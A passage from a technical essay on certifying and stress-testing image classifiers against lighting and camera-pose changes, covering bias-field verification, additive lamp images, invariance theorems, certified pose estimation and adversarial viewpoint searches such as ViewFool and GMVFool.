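*The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) included a benchmark of this kind for small colour photographs. The classifier had eight convolutional layers, and each of the 16 numbers could vary by 0.06. The verifiers had five minutes per problem. The method comes from *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* (2021), whose software could analyse networks with up to 11 million parameters, including some trained on ImageNet and magnetic resonance scans.

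Certified robustness also depends on training. *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2023) found that simple interval bounds were often very loose for bias fields, as in the two-pixel example. When networks were trained with bounds that keep track of the shared parameters, certified robustness was up to 31% higher, and ordinary accuracy was also better.

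Ladner and colleagues list 30 benchmarks for the 2026 competition, and none has a bias field or lighting in its name or stated application.

A smooth field can't reproduce the sharp edge of the post's shadow. But the proof doesn't rely on smoothness, so any fixed set of pictures can replace the 16 patterns, including photographs of the scene under different lamps.

### Adding up the lamps

A camera sensor counts light. In each pixel, the charge is proportional to the light that arrives, until the pixel is full. Light from a lamp reaches the pixel directly or after bouncing off walls and other objects, and each surface reflects a fixed fraction of it. A second lamp doesn't change these fractions. With the scene and the camera fixed, the sensor image under several lamps is therefore the sum of the images under each lamp alone:

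x = x₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N

Here xᵢ is the image with only lamp i on at its normal strength, wᵢ is the lamp's strength relative to normal, and x₀ is the image from any light that stays constant. If each strength may vary between two limits, the resulting images form a linear input set. Shadows, highlights, colours and reflections between surfaces are exact because each xᵢ contains them. The images can be photographs, so the method doesn't need a scene model.

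An image has three pixels, and lamps A and B are the only lights in the scene. An object casts a shadow on pixel 2 under lamp A and on pixel 3 under lamp B.

| Pixel | Lamp A alone | Lamp B alone | Both at normal strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

With strengths a and b, the pixels are

x₁ = 0.4a + 0.2b, x₂ = 0.3b, x₃ = 0.3a

Let both strengths vary from 0.5 to 1.5. Pixel 1 then ranges from 0.3 to 0.9, and the other two range from 0.15 to 0.45. Suppose that the classifier's margin is

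m = x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + 0.15

Bounding each pixel separately gives a worst case of 0.3 − 0.45 − 0.45 + 0.15 = −0.45, so the proof fails. That case would need both lamps at half strength for pixel 1 and both at one and a half times normal for the other pixels. Substituting the lamp strengths first gives

m = 0.1a − 0.1b + 0.15 ≥ 0.05 − 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.05

The margin is positive at every permitted setting, which makes this a certificate.

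A real classifier has many layers, but the software still starts by adding a linear layer whose weights are the lamp images and whose inputs are a and b. Brückner and Lomuscio's theorem for their blur layer already allows several parameters at once. The pixel stage needs no over-approximation, and a verifier can split the ranges of a and b if the first attempt fails. The difficulty of verification depends mainly on the number of lamps and the size of the network, not on how complicated the shadows are.

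### From the sensor to the stored picture

Stored photographs are not plain sensor readings, so the sum can fail after the light has reached the sensor.

Clipping is the easiest problem to fix. If both lamps in the example run at twice their normal strength, pixel 1 should be 1.2, but the camera records 1. Clipping replaces a pixel value x with min(x, 1), which equals 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The max term is a ReLU, so a verifier can include clipping exactly.

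Before storing a picture, cameras also apply a gamma curve, often close to the power 1/2.2. If each of two lamps alone gives a sensor value of 0.2, the camera stores each value as 0.48. Adding the stored values gives 0.96, but the correct stored value with both lamps on is 0.4^(1/2.2), or 0.66. The software should therefore add the sensor values before applying the curve. According to Ladner and colleagues, the winning verifier of 2026 already handles curved functions such as sigmoids and sines, so the gamma curve should not be a serious obstacle.

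Automatic exposure makes each pixel's recorded value depend on the brightness of the whole image. Raising lamp B in the example from 1 to 1.5 changes the sensor image from (0.6, 0.3, 0.3) to (0.7, 0.45, 0.3). If the camera keeps the average at 0.4, it multiplies every pixel by 0.83 and records (0.58, 0.37, 0.25). Pixel 3 gets darker although no lamp has dimmed. The multiplier depends on all the lamp strengths, so a proof has to bound a ratio unless the user locks the exposure.

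A moving lamp is harder, because the lamp image xᵢ itself changes. Suppose the post's shadow is at 10 cm along the wall for one lamp position and at 20 cm for another. For a lamp halfway between them, the shadow is at 15 cm, but averaging the two lamp images gives two half-dark shadows, at 10 and 20 cm. The sum still describes any number of lamps at fixed positions, but a proof for every position in between needs extra bounds, much as a proof for a moving camera does.

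### Networks that ignore overall brightness

A suitable network design removes the need for some of these bounds. Neural network layers normally add constants called biases to their outputs, but Geng, Ye and colleagues (2022) leave them out in *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias*. If every pixel is multiplied by a positive number s, every output of the first linear layer is also multiplied by s. ReLUs preserve this factor, since max(0, sz) = s · max(0, z), and so do the later layers. The final scores are therefore all multiplied by s, and the same label still has the highest score.

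This is a certificate for every image and every positive s, and it needs no verifier. It covers dimming all the lights by the same factor, and automatic exposure as long as no pixel clips. It still holds if a pure power curve is applied to the image, because (sx)^γ = s^γ · x^γ. Subtracting an average colour from the image at the start, a common preparation step, would invalidate the argument.

Removing the biases reduced accuracy only slightly. On ImageNet, Geng and colleagues' ResNet-50 classified 75.4% of images correctly with biases and 73.8% without. When they multiplied the pixel values by 0.1, accuracy fell to 47.3% with biases and stayed at 73.8% without. The bias-free network kept that accuracy even at 0.0001, but only because the test didn't round the pixel values. A photograph stored with 256 brightness levels would be completely black at that point, and sensor noise would cause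 errors well before then.

Geng and colleagues also prove that if two images get the same label and switch on exactly the same ReLUs, every mixture of the two also gets that label, because the network is linear between them. The same holds for any number of images. Applied to lamp images, this would certify every combination of lamp strengths, with no upper limit. But the condition is very strict. The team found many suitable pairs for tiny networks with about 30% accuracy, a few for networks with about 80%, and none for networks above 90%. Certifying useful networks therefore still requires a verifier that can split cases.

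### The illumination cone

So far we have considered only a short list of lamps. In 1998, Belhumeur and Kriegman asked what set of images an object can produce under all possible combinations of distant lights, with the object and the camera fixed. Because light adds, adding two of these images or changing the brightness of one gives another image in the set. The set is therefore a convex cone, which they called the illumination cone. It exists for objects of any shape and material, including those that cast shadows on themselves.

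For a convex matte object, they showed how to build the cone from as few as three photographs. A matte, or Lambertian, surface looks equally bright from every direction. Its brightness under one distant light is

x = max(0, ρ n · s)

where ρ is the fraction of light that the surface reflects, n is its normal (the direction it faces) and s gives the light's direction and strength. The maximum with 0 accounts for surfaces that face away from the light. The product ρn contains three unknown numbers for each pixel. Three photographs under suitably different lights give three equations, provided that the light reaches every visible point in all of them. Convexity matters because a hollow or a protruding part could cast a shadow that the formula misses.

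The cone is exact, but with m different surface directions in the picture, it can have up to m(m − 1) edges, and a proof over the whole cone would need a weight for each. A 32 × 32 picture with a different direction at every pixel could require more than a million weights. The cone also contains the completely black image, in which no object is visible, so a useful certificate has to restrict the lights, for example by requiring a minimum amount of light from the sky.

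### Nine numbers for a matte object

Basri and Jacobs proved in 2003 that a much smaller description, made of nine basis images, closely approximates how a convex matte object looks under any distant lighting. The approximation works because a matte surface collects light from a whole hemisphere, so fine detail in the lighting has little effect on the surface's brightness. One basis image depends only on the surface's reflectance, three also vary linearly with the surface normal, and five vary quadratically with it.

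Nine images capture at least 98% of the energy (the sum of squared brightness over all surface directions) for any distant lighting, and 99.2% for a single distant lamp. *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (2018), which uses the same description to search for harmful lighting, cites an error of about 1% in pixel intensity.

A certificate, however, depends on the largest error at any pixel. For a single lamp at an angle θ from the surface normal, write c = cos θ. The true brightness of a white surface is max(0, c), and the nine-image approximation works out as

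3/32 + c/2 + 15c²/32

At c = 0, where the surface passes into its own shadow, the true value is 0 but the approximation gives 0.094. This error is 24 of the 255 brightness steps, or 12 times the pixel-norm radius of 2/255 at which proofs already fail for many images. The worst error is smaller under broad light such as an overcast sky. A proof could cover only such light, or it could add a tolerance for each pixel that is larger near shadow edges.

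The result also holds only under strict conditions, which exclude highlights, nearby lamps, shadows that one part of an object casts on another, and light reflected between surfaces. A matte ball fits these conditions well, but a car doesn't, so exact images of the car under a chosen list of lamps would be a better starting point.

With nine images, a verifier would have nine inputs, fewer than the 16 in the 2022 bias-field benchmark, so the necessary software seems to exist already, apart from the tolerances. The same short search found no verifier applied to mixtures of lamp images or to relit scene models. It did not separately cover proofs about moving shadows, and it could easily have missed work under another name. The physics does not rule out proofs about lighting changes, at least for lamps at fixed positions.

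### Lighting learned from photographs

The closest result the search found is statistical. In *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a generator on photographs of real scenes, with each scene photographed under 25 different lights. The generator takes one photograph and 256 further numbers and returns the same scene under another light. The permitted set consists of all the pictures it can produce from numbers within a chosen distance of zero. Near the limit of that distance, some of these pictures have dark shadows across part of the scene, which no brightness formula could add.

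The task was to label the material at each pixel, such as fabric or plastic. A network trained under one fixed light labelled 37.2% of pixels correctly, but 14.9% under the worst lighting found in a search of the full set. Training on the worst cases raised the 14.9% to 35.4%.

To obtain certificates, Wong and Kolter applied randomized smoothing to the 256 numbers. The smoothed network labelled 30.7% of pixels correctly under ordinary lighting changes. At a radius of 7.35, which includes half of the lighting changes in their validation photographs, it had certificates for 12.4% of pixels. This is low, but the task is difficult even without a change of lighting.

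Strictly speaking, the certificate covers only the generated pictures, which may not include the real lighting changes. Wong and Kolter prove that a well-trained generator comes close to the pictures it learned from, and they measured a small average error on 30 new scenes. But their certificate adds no margin for the remaining difference between the generated pictures and real photographs.

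## What a certificate assumes about the real scene

Other certificates for moving cameras and changing lights apply to images computed from a formula or a scene model. Like Wong and Kolter's certificate, they do not extend to the real photographs that a deployed classifier receives.

Let P(κ) be the photograph that the real camera takes at pose or lighting κ, and let Ω̂ be the set of images that the verifier has checked. The argument from the certificate to the road has two premises:

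1. The classifier gives the correct label to every image in Ω̂.
2. For every κ in the stated range B, the photograph P(κ) lies in Ω̂.

Together, the two premises imply that the classifier labels every photograph in the range correctly. A verifier proves premise 1. Methods such as abstract rendering prove that Ω̂ contains every computed image I(κ), but premise 2 requires Ω̂ to contain every photograph in the range. A sticker on the sign can make premise 2 false, and so can a bend in a sign that the proof treats as flat. The certificate then still holds for the computed images but guarantees nothing about the photograph.

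### No certificate for every scene at once

A classifier certified for all possible scenes would not need premise 2, because its certificate would hold whichever scene the camera faced. Theorems from the early 1990s rule out such a classifier.

A view invariant is a quantity that software can compute from one image and that has the same value from every viewpoint. The label from a classifier that recognised every object from every side would be a view invariant. Burns, Weiss and Riseman (1993), in *View variation of point-set and line-segment features*, proved that no general view invariant exists for any number of points in three dimensions. A general view invariant must work for every arrangement of the points and can't be a constant. The result holds for true perspective and for two simpler camera models: weak perspective, which scales the whole object by a single distance, and orthographic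 projection, which ignores distance.

Clemens and Jacobs (1991), in *Space and time bounds on indexing 3D models from 2D images*, reached the same conclusion for point objects while studying lookup tables that match image features to known objects. Even with error-free images, each object needs a two-dimensional surface of table entries, whereas one entry per object would be enough if an invariant existed.

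Four beads are enough to show that two scenes can look the same from the front but different from the side. In the first scene, the beads hang at (0, 0, 0), (4, 0, 1), (0, 4, 0) and (1, 1, 2), where the coordinates are horizontal position, height and depth. The second scene is identical except that the fourth bead is at (1, 1, 5). A distant camera in front records only horizontal position and height, so both scenes give the same picture. A camera at the side records depth and height, so the fourth bead appears at (2, 1) in the first scene and at (5, 1) in the second.

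A view invariant has one value for all pictures of the first scene and one for all pictures of the second. Because the scenes share a picture, the two values must be equal. *Limitations of Non Model-Based Recognition Schemes* (Moses and Ullman, 1992) extends this to any two objects made of points by replacing the points of one with the points of the other, one at a time. After each replacement, the old and new objects look identical when viewed along the line that joins the old point to the new one. The value therefore stays the same throughout the sequence, so a view invariant has the same value for all such objects.

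Allowing some errors does not help much. Moses and Ullman report that the function must still be constant if, for each object, it fails on less than about 14% of viewing directions, counting the failures of all sufficiently similar objects together.

These theorems concern every viewing direction, while a certificate may cover only a few degrees, but they also limit robustness to small turns. If no 1° turn of any object from any starting view changed the label, no 90° turn would either, because a 90° turn is a series of 1° turns. A classifier therefore can't be robust to even 1° turns for all objects and all starting views unless it gives everything the same label. The theorems don't rule out a certificate, because it applies only to a specified scene and starting pose.

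### Lighting has the same problem

An illumination invariant is a function of an image that has the same value for an object under every light. It is discriminative if it gives different values to at least two images. *In search of illumination invariants* (Chen, Belhumeur and Jacobs, 2000) proved that matte objects have no discriminative illumination invariants.

Chen and colleagues' theorem applies to any two smooth images in which no pixel is completely black, and to two distant lamps. The lamps can be almost anywhere, as long as the sum of their direction vectors does not point along the camera's axis. Ignoring light that bounces between surfaces, the theorem shows that some smooth matte object looks like the first image under one lamp and the second image under the other. An illumination invariant must therefore give both images the same value. When the proof includes bounced light,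 it covers only continuous invariants.

The object is easy to construct when one lamp is at the camera and the other is far to the right. If a pixel has brightness J under the camera lamp and I under the side lamp, the surface there must fall towards the side lamp with slope I/J. Take a surface of uniform grey, with a reflectance of 0.67 and two parts:

| Part | Slope | Under the camera lamp | Under the side lamp |
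|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A flat board painted with reflectances of 0.6 and 0.3 looks exactly the same as the folded surface under the camera lamp. When the lamp moves, the 0.6 part of the board stays twice as bright as the 0.3 part for as long as light reaches the board. On the folded surface, the brighter part becomes the darker one. One photograph under the camera lamp cannot show which will happen.

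Applying the same construction to every pixel gives a grey relief that looks like a stop sign under one lamp and a speed-limit sign under the other.

### What the theorems leave open

That relief is unlikely to appear on a road. The theorems rule out guarantees for all possible objects, but many useful guarantees cover a narrower set.

Restricting the objects can make invariants possible. For objects with mirror symmetry, Moses and Ullman found that the distance between the points of one symmetric pair, divided by the same distance for another pair, stays the same under rotation and scaling in orthographic projection. If a face has eyes 6 cm apart and mouth corners 5 cm apart, the ratio in the image is 1.2 from any direction in which the points in each pair are visible and distinct. But the class of all point objects close to some prototype, such as an average face, still has no useful invariant.

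Identifying an object is easier when it comes from a finite list of known objects. Basri and Moses (1999), in *When is it Possible to Identify 3D Objects From Single Images*, studied objects made of points that don't all lie in one plane, under a simplified camera model. Two such objects share at most one view, unless one is a stretched or sheared copy of the other. In a list of 1,000 objects with no such copies, each object has at most 999 ambiguous viewing directions and can be identified from any other. This result assumes exact measurements, but real cameras have finite resolution, and *What Is a 'Degenerate' View?* points out that the probability of a misleading view is then not negligible.

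The theorems also allow classifiers that are usually right. *View Based Methods can achieve Bayes-Optimal 3D Recognition* (2007) shows that a system can reach the lowest possible error rate by comparing two-dimensional views, without building a three-dimensional model. For lighting, Chen and colleagues found that the direction in which brightness changes most steeply at a point is fairly insensitive to the lamp's position. They confirmed this with more than 20 million measurements from 1,280 photographs of 20 objects.

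The networks without biases that Geng and colleagues studied are also consistent with the theorem, because their guarantee covers only changes in overall brightness, which never swap the bright and dark parts of a surface.

### Allowing for rendering error

Premise 2 becomes easier to defend if the certificate leaves room for rendering error. Suppose that no pixel of the photograph ever differs from the computed image by more than δ:

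|P(κ) − I(κ)| ≤ δ at every pixel, for every κ in B

Widening Ω̂ by δ at both ends of every pixel's range produces a set that contains every photograph. A verifier can then check whether the label still holds throughout that set.

The two-pixel network from the first section shows how this reduces the margin. Its pixels ranged from 0.4 to 0.6 and from 0.3 to 0.5, and its smallest margin was 0.05. For this network, widening the ranges by δ lowers the smallest margin by exactly δ. With a rendering error of 0.02, about five of the 255 brightness steps, the margin is 0.03 and the certificate still holds. With an error of 0.06, the smallest margin is −0.01 and the certificate fails. This time the failure is real within the widened set, because setting both pixels to 0.56 produces that negative margin.

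A user who knows how sensitive the margin is to pixel errors can skip the second run of the verifier. If a pixel error of δ changes the margin by at most Lδ, the certificate still holds whenever the smallest proved margin exceeds Lδ. L is 1 in this example but is often much larger for deep networks, so their certificates over a range of poses would probably tolerate very little rendering error.

Sharp edges make this worse, as they did for pixel-norm balls. If the scene model puts a black-and-white edge half a pixel from its true position, some pixels will be wrong by about 0.5, far too much for a useful certificate.

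Misalignment is better treated as a change of pose than included in δ. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a half-pixel shift corresponds to about 0.03° of yaw. If the photograph taken at 2° closely matches the rendering at 2.03°, the certificate only has to cover an extra 0.03° of yaw, and δ only has to cover differences in colour and brightness. This works only when the whole picture shifts together, not when one object in the scene model is out of place.

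### Can anyone know δ at every pose?

The obvious way to find δ is to take photographs at measured poses and compare them with renderings. This leaves the poses between the photographs unchecked, no matter how many photographs are within δ of their renderings.

Testing at random poses supports only a statistical claim. If the error is within δ in all of 300 photographs taken at random poses, a tester can be 95% confident that it exceeds δ at no more than 1% of poses. If the classifier is also certified for the widened set, the tester can be equally confident that it fails at no more than 1% of poses drawn from the same distribution.

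A guarantee for every pose needs a further assumption about smoothness. If the rendering error changes by at most L per degree and the photographs are h degrees apart, DeepG's Lipschitz correction adds L·h/2 to the largest measured error. Here, however, L must also account for how quickly photographs of the real scene change. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, 1° of yaw moves the middle of the picture by 17.5 pixels. If sharp edges blur over one pixel, a pixel's brightness can change by up to 17.5 per degree, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. The photograph and the rendering can change in opposite directions, so L could be 35. Keeping the correction below 0.01 would then require photographs less than 0.0006° apart, or about 8,750 photographs for 5° of yaw.

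Better knowledge of the scene could reduce that number, since most pixels are not on edges. But the assumption is hard to prove. A flickering lamp would violate it, because the photograph would change while the camera stood still. Errors in the measured pose also matter. If the recorded yaw is off by 0.01°, a pixel on a sharp edge can appear wrong by 0.17 even when the scene model is perfect.

### Certified bounds on the camera's pose

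Two projects from 2026 have tried to extend guarantees to camera images. Both estimate the camera's pose relative to a flat target whose exact shape is known, such as a road sign. They use an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel, and turn its output into black-and-white pictures. This removes colour and shading, so the remaining rendering error can be measured by counting wrong pixels.

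Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, build a renderer from the target's shape and the pinhole formula. They use its pictures to train a network that estimates the pose, then test the network on a grid of poses. Their bound on the error at any pose is

(a + η)(L_c L_e + 1) + L_e n + ε

Here ε is the largest error on the grid and η is the grid spacing. The ambiguity a is the greatest distance between two poses that produce the same picture. L_c limits how fast the picture changes with the pose, and L_e limits how fast the estimate changes with the picture. The term L_e n allows for rendering error, where n is the square root of the permitted number of wrong pixels.

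For clean pictures, n is 0. The team used a grid spacing of 50 mm and 5° and found that no two poses on the grid gave the same picture, so they set a to 0.

| | Slow-vehicle sign | Small copy of runway markings |
|---|---|---|
| Camera distance | 0.35–1.5 m | 1.2–4 m |
| Grid poses | 1.58 million | 5.83 million |
| Largest grid error | 375 mm, 16.0° | 1,963 mm, 24.5° |
| Certified bound | 434 mm, 21.8° | 2,033 mm, 31.5° |

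The runway bound is too loose to be useful. A device that ignored the camera and always reported the middle of the permitted region would be off by at most about 1,640 mm or 20°. The network's guarantee is worse than this, although its median errors are much smaller, at 128 mm and 2.5°.

The sign's bound is tighter, but at least one of the constants behind it is too small. Two of the grid poses are directly in front of the sign, at 0.5 m and 1.5 m. The estimate at each pose is within 375 mm of the true value, so the two estimates must differ by at least 249 mm. But with the reported L_c of 1 and L_e of 0.165, moving the camera 1,000 mm could change the estimate by at most 165 mm.

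The problem is probably L_c, which Santa Cruz and colleagues state without deriving. A black-and-white picture changes by whole pixels, so even a tiny movement can change it by 1, and no finite L_c can be exactly right. The ambiguity of 0 is also established only on the grid. The reported test poses come from the same grid, so they cannot reveal larger errors between its points. The 434 mm is therefore better read as an estimate than a proved limit.

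There is little evidence from real pictures. At full resolution, the corners of the real and computed signs were up to about 3 pixels apart. In a test with other objects in view, the camera recorded 1,320 frames of the runway markings while three of the six pose numbers varied. Santa Cruz and colleagues show the errors for 12 frames. They conclude that, on synthetic images, every error stayed within the bounds.

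### A set of possible poses

*Perception with Guarantees* returns a set of poses that should contain the true one. Before the camera is in use, the software divides the permitted poses into boxes and computes, for each box, an outline that contains the target as seen from every pose in the box. When a picture arrives, the software discards the boxes whose outlines don't fit, then uses the positions of the target's corners to narrow the remaining boxes.

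This avoids the questionable constants, but it still needs a version of premise 2. The target must be clearly visible and the only object in the picture. At most 1% of the pixels, or 3,072, may be wrong, and the camera must never miss a pixel along the target's edges. The team chose the 1% limit from experience with the camera and did not prove that it bounds the rendering error.

The team tested the method on 138 real pictures of the slow-vehicle sign, using a motion-capture system to measure the true poses. The returned set contained the true pose every time. If the pictures were a random sample, this would show with 95% confidence that the method fails on at most about 2% of similar pictures. The test used only one sign and one camera, so it is weak evidence about other conditions. The paper lists bad weather and deliberate changes to the target as possible problems.

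On average, the returned set filled 5.5% of the permitted region for raw pictures and 1.2% after simple noise removal. Even these small percentages can leave a lot of uncertainty, because the region has six dimensions. A set that covered 48% of the range in each dimension would fill only 1.2% of the volume, but in this test it would leave an uncertainty of 48 cm in each position coordinate. The method took 2 to 3 seconds per picture.

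### Why a known target is easier

Both methods can avoid the invariance theorems because the target's exact shape is known. They need a function that works for this sign or these markings, not for every object. An ordinary classifier has to recognise trucks and dogs whose shapes nobody has measured, and no list of polygons describes all of them.

Santa Cruz and colleagues come closest to classification with a detector that decides whether their target is present. It estimates the target's pose, renders the target at many nearby poses and looks for a match. When pictures are noisy, the detector has to accept approximate matches. Their argument then covers only missed targets, so the detector could still mistake a similar sign for the target. Ruling that out would again require an assumption about the scenes the camera will record, namely that every picture without the target differs from all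 the rendered ones by more than the permitted noise.

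## Searching rendered scenes for views and lighting that cause errors

A certificate needs a scene model that is accurate at every pose in its range. A search for errors can use a rougher model, because it only has to find one view that causes an error, which a tester can check with a single photograph. Search also works on networks far too large for current verifiers, and over viewpoint changes as large as a full circle around an object. However, it gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, which is loose if the search is weak.

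### The search loop

Most searches repeat four steps:

1. Draw some parameter values, such as camera poses, from a probability distribution.
2. Render the scene for each of them.
3. Run the classifier on the pictures and compute its loss. The usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label.
4. Move the distribution towards the values with the highest loss.

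Suppose only yaw varies, and its distribution is a bell curve with mean 10° and standard deviation σ = 4°. The search draws four angles. Each angle's offset ε is its distance from the mean, in units of σ.

| Yaw | Offset ε | Probability of the correct label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6° | −1 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 8° | −0.5 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| 12° | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 14° | 1 | 0.30 | 1.20 |

The average of loss times offset is 0.30, which is positive because the angles on the right have higher losses. With a step size of 1, the mean moves by σ × 0.30 = 1.2°, to 11.2°, where the next round starts. The search needs only the classifier's output probabilities, so it also works on a network whose weights are secret.

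In 2018, Alcorn and colleagues compared three ways to search for a pose that makes the classifier give an object a particular wrong label, which is harder than finding just any error. For the median pair of object and target label, random search succeeded in 78% of runs. A search that estimated the gradient of the loss by slightly raising and lowering each pose parameter succeeded in 92%. A third search computed the gradient directly with a differentiable renderer, but the gradients were very noisy and it succeeded in only 32%. The third figure is not strictly comparable with the others, but it suggests that a more sophisticated search can be less effective.

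The same study is often cited for finding that poses that fool one network also fool others, but its result for AlexNet, an older network, is little evidence of a shared weakness. AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong with high confidence, but it also misclassified 99.67% of random poses of the same objects.

### ViewFool and GMVFool

Alcorn and colleagues needed a ready-made computer model of each object. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, instead fitted a radiance field to 100 pictures of each object, which makes the method usable on real things. Their search looks for a distribution p over the six pose numbers that maximises

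average loss over p + λ · H(p)

H is the entropy, which is larger when the distribution is more spread out, and λ sets the weight of the entropy term. Without this term, the distribution tends to shrink towards a single pose, where a tester could not place a real camera exactly and where the error might come from a flaw in the radiance field.

Taking derivatives through the renderer for one 400 × 400 picture would have required more than 300 gigabytes of graphics memory, so ViewFool estimates the direction from samples, as in the yaw example. It takes 100 steps with 50 renderings each, or 5,000 renderings per object.

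With λ = 0, the standard deviation in yaw was 4.6°, and ResNet-50 misclassified 92.0% of the views drawn from the final distributions. With λ = 0.01, the standard deviation grew to 21.6°, and the misclassified share fell only to 88.8%. The regions that cause errors are therefore broad, unlike the hundredth of a degree at which the stop-sign classifier in the first section failed. A camera moving past such an object could stay in one of these regions for many frames.

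A single bell curve can settle on only one bad region, but an object may have several, for example one from behind and another from above. Ruan and colleagues therefore used a mixture of K bell curves in their method, GMVFool:

p(u) = ω₁N(u; μ₁, σ₁²) + … + ω_K N(u; μ_K, σ_K²)

Here u is a rescaled version of the pose, and each component has its own weight ω, mean μ and spread σ. The search adjusts all three, so components that aren't needed for an object can shrink in weight or overlap with others. GMVFool took 3 minutes per object on one graphics processor, compared with 8 hours for ViewFool. Much of the speedup probably comes from a faster type of radiance field.

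### How much depends on the search

Ruan and colleagues ran the searches against four networks. EfficientNet-B0 is a small convolutional network, and DeiT-B is a transformer like Swin-B. The table gives the share of misclassified views.

| Search | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B0 | DeiT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 64.12% | 79.18% | 32.25% | 19.88% |
| ViewFool | 91.50% | 95.64% | 80.37% | 73.85% |
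| GMVFool, 1 component | 92.13% | 95.78% | 80.61% | 74.02% |
| GMVFool, 5 components | 91.56% | 95.62% | 78.91% | 70.16% |

Swin-B does well on most random views, but guided searches find large regions of viewpoints where it does poorly. These searches reduce its lead over ResNet-50 from 44 percentage points to about 18. The extra components did not make the search more successful, but they made its results more varied, which matters more for training.

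In the 2022 experiments, however, the "random search" row was the average error over 100 random views per object, and the later table appears to use the same measure. A real random search would keep the worst of the 100 views. The average of 19.88% is compatible with very different results from such a search. If every object had errors at 19.88% of its views, the chance of missing all of them in 100 tries would be less than one in a billion, so the search would find an error for practically every object. If the errors were concentrated in a fifth of the objects, it would find errors for only about 20% of them all. The jump from 19.88% to 73.85% therefore exaggerates the advantage of a guided search over a real random one.

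The bound on worst-case accuracy is still valid, because the share of objects with at least one bad view can't be smaller than the average share of bad views. Swin-B's worst-case accuracy on these objects is therefore at most 26.15% according to ViewFool, while the random views alone would give an upper bound of only 80.12%.

Dong and colleagues also report errors at a single view per object, the centre of the final distribution. ResNet-50 misclassified 98 of 100 objects at this view and ViT-B/16 misclassified 92, although both had classified about 80% of ordinary views correctly. Some of these errors come from the radiance field, since the counts fell to 91 and 88 in images rendered from the original 3D models at the same poses.

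The difference was much larger when the camera could shift but not turn. ViT-B/16 misclassified 59 objects in the radiance-field pictures and 32 in the pictures from the original models. The search probably relied more on rendering flaws because its range contained few truly bad views. Any error from a rendered scene should therefore be treated as provisional until someone has checked it. In a small check with eight real objects, views near the predicted ones made ResNet-50 misclassify every object except an orange.

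### Training on the views that cause errors

To reduce these errors, Alcorn and colleagues added the bad views of 30 objects to AlexNet's training data. The network mostly learned those particular objects. Its error rate on random poses of them fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but it was still 89.2% on seven other objects from the same classes.

Ruan and colleagues used more objects, 1,000 computer models in 100 ImageNet categories, and kept a tenth of them for testing. Their viewpoint adversarial training alternates between using GMVFool to search for distributions of views that cause errors in the current network and training the network on pictures from those distributions mixed with ordinary photographs. To save time, each round updates the distributions for only some of the objects. Half of the time, an object is also assigned the distribution of another object in its category, because similar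 objects, such as two sofas, tend to be misclassified from similar views. Sharing distributions keeps the network from adapting to a narrow set of views.

| Training | ResNet-50, ordinary photographs | ResNet-50, under GMVFool | ViT-B/16, ordinary photographs | ViT-B/16, under GMVFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 85.60% | 8.98% | 92.88% | 29.10% |
| Plus common views | 85.76% | 19.30% | 92.78% | 46.48% |
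| Plus random views | 85.82% | 33.52% | 92.78% | 67.34% |
| Plus ViewFool's views | 85.66% | 58.75% | 92.70% | 82.03% |
| Plus GMVFool's views | 85.70% | 59.61% | 92.56% | 83.13% |

The improvement is large, and ordinary accuracy barely falls. Training on random views alone produces about half of the improvement for ResNet-50 and 71% of it for ViT-B/16, so a large part of the problem was that the networks had rarely seen these objects from unusual sides. Against GMVFool's search, training with the mixture improved on single-component training by only about one percentage point.

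The gains are much smaller on pictures from other sources. ResNet-50's accuracy rose by 0.5 to 5.5 percentage points on five kinds of object in ordinary videos, for example from 38.82% to 39.75% on chairs. On ObjectNet, a collection of photographs with unusual viewpoints and backgrounds, it rose from 35.92% to 37.39%. Smaller gains are expected because these pictures don't show the worst views, but accuracy on chairs stayed below 40%, so there was plenty of room for improvement. The network probably learned some things that apply only to this style of rendering.

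### Fixed collections of bad views

Running a new search for every network takes a lot of computation, so both teams also published collections of the pictures they found. ImageNet-V has 10,000 pictures of 100 objects, found by ViewFool's search against ResNet-50. Dong and colleagues tested 40 classifiers on it. Most classified 70–80% of ordinary views correctly, but the best on ImageNet-V, a large transformer called MAE ViT-H, got 49.85%. ImageNet-V+ has about 100,000 pictures of 1,000 objects, found by GMVFool's search against ViT-B/16. MAE ViT-H got 29.37% on it.

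Ruan and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which learn from captioned pictures. These models can classify a picture without further training by picking the label whose text best matches it. In the table, "ordinary renderings" are pictures of the same 1,000 objects, made without searching for views that cause errors.

| Model | Image network | ImageNet photographs | Ordinary renderings | ImageNet-V+ |
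|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | ViT-B/16 | 66.06% | 52.88% | 26.22% |
| CLIP | ResNet-50 | 65.12% | 53.36% | 2.51% |
| CLIP | ViT-B/32 | 72.74% | 58.59% | 29.24% |
| CLIP | ViT-B/16 | 76.94% | 66.60% | 37.99% |
| CLIP | ViT-L/14 | 81.96% | 76.16% | 48.49% |
| BLIP | ViT-B/16 | 70.02% | 70.73% | 40.08% |
| BLIP-2 | ViT-L/14 | 73.86% | 76.38% | 50.05% |
| BLIP-2 | ViT-G/14 | 77.40% | 83.76% | 57.92% |

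Ruan and colleagues measure each model's drop in accuracy from its score on photographs and conclude that larger models are more robust to viewpoint. The ordinary renderings are a better baseline, since they show the same objects in the same style. From that baseline, all seven transformer models lose between 26 and 31 percentage points, whatever their size. The larger models start higher and so keep a larger share of their accuracy, 69% for the largest BLIP-2 model compared with 50% for ALBEF. They are therefore more robust if robustness is measured by the share of accuracy kept, but not if it is measured by points lost.

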